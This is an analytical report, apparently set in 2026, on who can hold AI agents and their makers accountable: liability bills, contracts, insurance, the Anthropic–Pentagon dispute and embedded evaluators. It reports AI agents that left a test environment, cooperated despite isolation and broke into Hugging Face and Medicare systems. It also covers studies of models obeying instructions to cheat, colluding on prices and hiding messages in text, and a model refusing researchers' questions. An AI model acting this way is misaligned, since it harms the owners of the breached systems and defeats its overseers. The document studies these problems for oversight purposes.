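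The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to hack anything. For a first violation, it can order a company to change its practices but usually cannot impose a fine.

### Why criminal intent is hard to place

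Most serious crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. America's main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. In the Medicare case, the model gained access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked it to.

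Courts often convict people of crimes they did not carry out themselves. An accomplice can be guilty of helping a burglar, but only if there is a burglary. An AI agent's break-in doesn't fit this pattern easily because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, courts generally cannot call an act illegal when the actor has no legal status. The case is easier when a person deliberately uses an agent to hack, since he is guilty for the same reason as someone who trains a dog to steal.

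Holding a company responsible may not fully solve the problem. A court can combine what the company's employees did, and some American courts have also added together what different employees knew. Those courts have been much more reluctant to assemble an intention that no employee had. If one engineer knows that agents can leave a test environment and another decides to extend the test, it doesn't follow that the company intended a break-in.

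Recklessness is easier to attribute to a person, because it means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A prosecutor can look at the decision to run the agent instead of the moment when it broke in. This approach is more promising for the second incident than for the first. Once a company has learned that its agents break into other people's systems, managers who run them again without better protection can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

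### Whom the AI Agent Accountability Act would reach

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk describes two kinds of defendant:

- An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

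The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences, or attempting or conspiring to commit them.

The operator's standard is awkward if it requires the agent to be reckless, because a court would then have to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk. Hawley avoids this difficulty in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he says users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". This makes the user's state of mind the one that matters, and the final wording should make this explicit.

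For developers, "had reason to know" is a much lower bar than intent. A developer could not escape liability under it by never testing what its agents can do. But it could also make people criminals for missing something they should have noticed, which criminal law usually punishes only in special cases. OpenAI could not have relied on ignorance in the Hugging Face case, since it was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. The argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

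Murphy says the heads of large AI companies could face prison. To convict one, a prosecutor would presumably still have to connect that person to the missing safeguard, which may be difficult in a company where several teams share the work. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a claimant if an AI agent wrongly stopped their benefits through access the agency had given it.

Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026, and the bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January. Supporters would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and those majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes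 two-thirds of each chamber.

### Contracts that move the cost to the customer

While Congress debates developers' liability, developers can use contracts to pass much of the cost to others. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Kim (2026) expects such terms, which companies draft on their own, to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future. But few of them deal specifically with agents. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed agent platforms' contracts and found mostly standard disclaimers.

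Suppose a flaw in the drafting agent's model causes the benefits agency to wrongly end 1,000 payments, and the agency has to pay each claimant $2,000. Under a "solely responsible" clause, the agency pays the whole $2 million, although only the provider could have corrected the model. The agency could also have acted otherwise, by testing the agent or buying another one. But if every large provider insists on the same clause, changing supplier won't give any of them a reason to fix its models.

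Such a clause does not bind the claimants, who never signed it, so a claimant could sue the provider directly if she could show that it owed her a duty of care. PYMNTS cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that these contracts do not bind regulators either, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. Congress could also restrict the clauses. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act (US Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

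### Making someone pay without proving intent

Liability for negligence depends on whether somebody was careless. At a congressional event reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), experts set out what a victim normally has to prove: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The agent's state of mind is irrelevant. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the audience that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

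The victim still has to find the careless decision, which may require logs and training data that only the company has. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the agent caused her harm. The technology chief of GovTech Singapore argues in The Business Times that strict liability removes the incentive to test an agent properly, because careful and careless companies pay the same.

Careful and careless companies pay the same for each accident, but careful ones have fewer accidents. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and $1 million of testing cuts that chance to 2%. Testing lowers the company's expected payout from $5 million to $1 million, a saving of $4 million for $1 million spent. The objection is much stronger if the company owns only $5 million, because it can't lose more than that. Testing then saves it only $400,000 on average, less than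 the $1 million it costs.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that has to cover the full $50 million would charge a careless company about $5 million and a careful one about $1 million, plus its own costs. One proposal at the congressional event would copy the Price-Anderson Act, under which operators of American nuclear reactors buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident through a common pool. The act also caps their liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above the cap.

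Insurers would struggle to set the price. Keith reports that AI is changing quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weakness. An insurer of 100 factories can expect few of them to burn down in the same week, but one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from 100 customers at once. As with industry-funded pools, customers gain nothing from being careful unless the insurer can tell them from careless ones.

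Negligence, strict liability and insurance are good ways to compensate victims and make organisations pay. They can stop a harmful practice if they make it expensive enough for the organisation. Individual managers mostly face no penalty unless the organisation itself punishes them.

### Does the law always find someone?

These cases support the view that identifiable people hold the power. PYMNTS reports that, since January 2026, California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. Florida's attorney general has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI, though the claims are only allegations until a court rules.

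But in the older cases the one who paid was usually a government, and it paid years late. Courts punished individuals only in the Horizon prosecutions, and those individuals were the victims. Robodebt is particularly discouraging because its investigators had much more to work with than investigators of AI agents often will: a simple formula, written legal warnings and the power to make officials testify. They still ended with two corruption findings and no prosecutions.

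It may be better to judge people on what they did before and after the agent acted. Withnell and Wilson had to answer for what they told other officials, which was much easier to establish than their share of the blame for 433,000 people's debts. In the Medicare case, we may never be able to say that a person chose the break-in, but OpenAI's staff knew about it in August and waited until September to report it. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome it. If the law set a deadline and made a named person responsible for meeting it, a court could punish a late report without deciding what the agent intended.

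## Can anyone still refuse or stop the structure?

To prevent a break-in, rather than just report it within two days, somebody has to refuse to run the agents or stop them in time. That could be the staff, the agents themselves, the company that supplies them, or the owners and officials in charge.

### Employees who asked for a brake

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

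More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Nobody refused to do anything by signing the letter. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it does not call for a pause, only for the ability to brake if necessary. People who run AI companies want the government's help to slow them down because, they say, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Critch describes the same difficulty in the production web.

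The signatories agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

Most of the employees who signed probably risked little, because several of their employers were sympathetic. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in these statements to slow down.

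The employees could also walk out. Few people can do their jobs, so a company that lost several hundred researchers would struggle to train its next model. But the letter is about automating those jobs. Once AI agents do most of the research, a walkout may no longer stop it, just as the benefits agency's clerks lose their veto when agents fill enough posts. Researchers who want binding limits probably have more bargaining power now than they will later.

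### Who cheats when told to?

AI agents that replace staff could in principle refuse bad orders, as staff can. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how readily people give dishonest instructions and how people and machines respond to them.

In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

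| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, they only had to turn it towards profit. (Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which may be a little harsh on people who chose the middle.)

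The director of the benefits agency could do something similar by telling her agents to maximise savings. She would never have to order anyone to end an honest claimant's payments, so no clerk or agent would receive an unlawful order that they could refuse.

Later studies looked at what happens when the order is explicit. In one, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and gave the instructions to 975 others, who earned more if they followed them. They also gave the instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the experiment with a task in which people could hide their earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

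People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models obeyed less often in the tax task because tax evasion breaks a well-known rule.

They also tried adding reminders to be honest, or "guardrails", which ranged from a general statement about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting the die. They placed each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever reminder it received. In the die task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the request. Milder reminders in that position worked better in the tax task, except with Llama.

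This is discouraging because the most effective reminder has to name the specific misconduct in advance. Someone also has to add the reminder, and a director who wants dishonest results has no reason to. An outside body might have to control that part of the instructions.

The participants had only small sums at stake and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are not a reliable guide to how agents in a ministry would behave today. The Hugging Face attack is more recent, but it is a different kind of evidence because no one had ordered those agents to attack.

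Developers can train agents to refuse more often, but a customer who wants obedience can then look for another supplier, as the US government did in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses there. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

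On 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to drop these exceptions, although the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force it to change the model under the Defense Production Act. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, copied on the Effective Altruism Forum, he notes that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. He accepted that the department was free to choose other contractors.

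The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation also kept contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The government argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

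The government's position has some merit, because while Claude was the only model on classified networks, Anthropic's terms largely determined what the military could do there with AI, and nobody had elected Anthropic. Lazar makes a similar complaint about Apple and Google's role in contact tracing. But Anthropic was refusing two uses of its own product, and the department could buy another company's model. Designating Anthropic a risk went further than switching suppliers, because it also restricted what other companies could buy.

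On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent.

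Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

This reasoning is awkward for anyone who hopes that AI agents or their makers will restrain governments. The court accepted the possibility of refusal as a reason to exclude a supplier. A government could use the same argument to exclude a law-following agent, especially if the agent sometimes refused lawful work by mistake.

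Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Most suppliers could not survive a loss of that size. Seventeen former national security officials argue that the ruling will discourage other developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

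Anthropic kept its two exceptions, but they probably didn't prevent either use. Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and it has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter in which nearly 1,000 employees had urged the two companies to resist. Google and OpenAI may have negotiated their own limits. Even so, Anthropic's refusal can't do much to restrain the department when it has three other suppliers.

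### How long it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon needed more than six months to carry out Hegseth's order. Palantir, a defence technology company, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

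Some of the resistance came from the Pentagon's own staff. One technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the two sides would settle. Others complied because they did not want to end their careers, and some went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

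Gene Sharp listed deliberate inefficiency by officials as a way to resist a government. Here, officials used this tactic to keep an AI system running against the orders of the person in charge. People who have organised their work around an AI system may therefore make it harder to switch off, even if they could still do the work without it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic.

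Three weeks later, however, sources told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Several described it as part of Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reposts the BBC's account. The sources' information may have been out of date, Michael may have overstated the progress, or he may not have known everywhere Claude was running. The last explanation would be the most worrying, because officials can't shut down a system if they don't know where it is running.

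The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson confirmed this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The statement came 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline. The department still stopped much faster than Saunders had predicted, and it did so during a war.

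The losses from the change are harder to measure. Michael said the change had "been great" and that many Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That difference is partly due to the government's platform, where the official could not build agents or connect AI to an inbox, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude alone.

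The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other AI models, which shows that a determined government can change supplier in months. But nobody tested whether the military could go back to working without AI. The British Post Office may be closer to an organisation that cannot stop, since it was still using Horizon in 2025, long after the scandal became public.

### Stopping a model before anyone depends on it

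OpenAI's system was easier for its executives to stop in 2026 because it was still in development. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also paused training in August and September, and shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even if the breach left OpenAI little choice, Altman and his colleagues made the decision to pause. This supports the view that identifiable people held the power, at least at that stage. It also weakens the excuse that competition prevents any one company from slowing down. A pause takes time and may let rivals gain ground, but the company can evidently withstand a short one.

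No customer had organised their work around a model that OpenAI had not released. If the company withdrew a model that thousands of businesses were using, each would have to replace it, as the Pentagon had to replace Claude. Stopping a system is therefore least disruptive before its release, when there is also the least evidence of what it will do.

How hard it is to stop a system after release depends on what happens while it is off. Suppose the director of the benefits agency finds a serious fault in her 2,000 drafting agents and switches them off for a working week. At 60,000 drafts a day, 300,000 decisions on flagged claims have to wait. If one in five of those claimants is ineligible and receives $200 a week, the agency wrongly pays out about $12 million, but everyone entitled to benefits still gets them. If agents also made the payments, switching those off would leave honest claimants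 without money, and the director would be under great pressure to turn them back on.

She can prepare for this by having the payment system repeat last month's payments whenever the agents are off, and by keeping enough trained clerks to handle urgent cases. She could switch the agents off for a day each year to check that the arrangement works, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

At both the Pentagon and OpenAI, a few people at the top could still stop or replace an AI system, although the Pentagon took months. The people below them had much less power. Staff at the AI companies could ask for a slowdown, and staff at the Pentagon could delay an order for a while. Anthropic could refuse some uses of Claude but could not prevent the Pentagon from buying another model. So the number of people who can stop an AI system seems to be shrinking, and claimants would depend on the director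 being willing to do it.

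## Does dividing power create real checks?

Claimants would be safer if somebody besides the director could stop the agents. On paper the clerks can, since they may reject any draft. But they approve drafts in batches, so they have no time to use their veto. For a check to be real, the checker has to meet four conditions:

- She can see the decision, and enough of the reasons for it, before it takes effect.
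- She can say no, and the decision then stops.
- She loses nothing by saying no, such as her job, her fee or her future access.
- She does not fail in the same cases as whoever she is checking.

The clerks fail the first condition. The contractor's own quality team might fail the third if its bonus depends on how much the agency saves. An AI agent that reviews the drafts could meet the first three, because it reads quickly and has no career to protect. But if it runs on the same model as the drafting agent, it will probably fail the fourth, and separating duties between the two will then achieve little.

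People can fail the fourth condition too. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest a flag, because the front-line staff relied on the same opaque outputs.

### Three checkers who err together

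Suppose three checkers review every draft, any one of them can block it, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. (All the figures here are illustrative.) If their mistakes are independent, a wrong draft gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in half of cases they err as one, so that if one misses the problem, they all do. They miss 10% in those cases and 0.1% in the others:

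0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

In the earlier example, the agency's agents produced about 1,200 wrong drafts a day. One checker would let through 120 of them, three independent checkers would let through about one, and three checkers whose errors are partly correlated would let through about 61. Adding more checkers of this last kind would hardly help, because even a hundred would miss 5% of the wrong drafts, or 60 a day.

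A less accurate checker can be more useful than another similar one if her mistakes are unrelated to the other checkers' mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer misses 30% of the wrong drafts, but for reasons unrelated to the AI checkers' mistakes. She and one AI checker would together miss 10% × 30%, or 3%, which is less than the three AI checkers miss together.

Extra vetoes also stop correct decisions. If each of three independent checkers wrongly blocks 5% of the correct drafts, together they block about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Somebody would have to recheck more than 8,000 drafts a day, and a director with a backlog would be tempted to drop a checker.

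### How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using data on more than 350 models from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

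The 60% figure can't go directly into the arithmetic above because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the agency needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. Exam questions also differ from benefit claims. Still, the result for accurate models is evidence against expecting AI checkers to become more independent as they improve.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a related problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models that acted as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The Hugging Face inquiry may have suffered from this, since the agents that analysed the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agents under review. (Reading very long transcripts might have the same effect whatever the model.)

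These findings bear on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's advice that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers. Using several suppliers should protect a government fairly well against secret loyalties, since a second developer has no reason to build in the same one, but it protects much less against honest mistakes.

Davidson and his co-authors also want branches of government to share AI capabilities, so that the executive is not the only branch with powerful systems. In the benefits case, parliament's auditors could have their own agents read all 60,000 drafts a day, which no human staff could do. This would help the auditors see what is in the drafts, but they could reject one only if a law gave them that power. They should also avoid renting the same model that the agency uses.

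### Checkers that cooperate with the agents they check

Agents whose errors start out independent can still end up acting together. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, tested whether models can hide messages in innocent-looking text. Most could barely do it, but GPT-4 was noticeably better.

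Those models are now old. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence because the agents that cooperated in it were supposed to be isolated from one another. A few of them held others back, but the benefits agency could not rely on voluntary restraint. It would be safer if the reviewing and drafting agents could communicate only through records that people can read.

### One agent with several masters

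Dividing power over an agent (a person, an organisation or an AI system) gives it several principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. This creates what economists and political scientists call the multiple principal problem. Suppose the benefits contractor answers to the finance ministry, which wants savings, and a regulator, which wants fewer wrongful flags. The contractor can blame the ministry's targets when the regulator complains about the threshold, and blame the regulator when the ministry complains about the savings. Neither knows exactly what the other asked for, so the contractor can do much as it likes. American government agencies gain similar freedom when Congress and the White House press them to pursue conflicting goals.

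An agent that sincerely tries to obey several authorities may end up satisfying none of them. Suppose the ministry orders a payments agent to end 1,000 payments a week, the regulator allows at most ten wrongful terminations, and only 600 claimants are ineligible. If the agent meets the ministry's target, it wrongly ends at least 400 payments. If it respects the regulator's limit, it can end at most 610. It has to disobey either the ministry or the regulator, and nobody has authorized it to choose which.

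Overseers may also leave the work to one another. If an audit costs $60,000 and saves each of three overseers $30,000, it is worth $90,000 to them jointly, but none would pay for it alone.

A single body could oversee the agent for all of them. That would end the excuses, but it would also remove the separate checks that dividing power was meant to create. It seems better to give each overseer a separate question to judge and its own veto, and to settle in advance which limit takes priority. For example, the regulator's cap on wrongful terminations could override the ministry's target.

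### Treating AI as a fourth power

*The Digital Gorilla* applies the idea of divided government to society as a whole. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. The paper does not claim that such systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

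Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list ways each actor can check the others. People can refuse to adopt a system, the state can ban it or require a kill switch, and a company can limit what its model does. If a government introduces an AI system during an emergency, they propose that its authorisation expire automatically and that an independent board be able to revoke it sooner. To stop AI systems from controlling what people know, they propose publicly run AI and a right for individuals to contest decisions. They argue that no single measure will be enough, because companies and governments find ways around each one.

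Their list is less persuasive about how AI systems check the other three actors. Its examples include manipulating people's choices and moving faster than regulators can. These are ways of exerting or escaping power rather than checking it, and the public gains little when AI systems outpace its regulators.

The proposal draws on James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that each branch of government should have "a will of its own" and that its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others. AI systems don't fit this pattern, because enterprises build and can retrain them. If the map counts the benefits contractor and its model as two powers that balance each other, it may show a check that doesn't exist.

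The definition also includes only systems that others cannot easily bypass, so a system that qualifies has already escaped some checks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that they use the label to show where new checks are needed. That is a reasonable use, though they leave the question of who is accountable for such a system to future work.

### Who can say no to an AI company?

Madison's rule about appointments is a useful test for the bodies that oversee AI companies, because the companies choose many of their overseers.

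| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Has it said no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | Whatever executives told it | It could dismiss the chief executive | Yes, but he returned within five days |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Safety practices and some assessors' unredacted findings | The release of a model | Not publicly |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly what the company shares with it | Nothing directly, but it elects directors | Not publicly |
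| External auditor under the White House Accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing | Not publicly |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Nothing | It can only criticise |
| Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing | Their reports are still to come |

The clearest refusal came in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him then lost their seats. The employees may have had good reason to object, since the board had explained itself poorly. Whether or not they did, they had more power than the board, because the company needed their work, even though the board had the legal authority to dismiss him.

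When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model. The committee's chair did not sit on the operating company's board, but most of the foundation's other directors did, so many of the people supervising the company were also running it.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

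President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and does not name a common auditor or testing method.

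According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A determined committee could treat that as a power to stop a release. The auditor only assesses, and the quoted text doesn't say it may publish its findings or stop anything.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

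In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that access matters because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

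METR, an outside evaluator, has the best access so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

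Redactions limited what an earlier, separate project could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word.

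OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve its staff and any further access, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

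Both may say publicly how such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. One critic points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

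These evaluators also probably have something to lose by being critical, since the companies select them and could decline to invite them back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want Anthropic's models to look safe. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

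Employees who help evaluators may risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

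None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release, so a critical report has an effect only if someone else acts on it. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to providing someone who can, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings and can halt a release. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. To stop an attack like that, the committee would also need authority over training and internal tests.
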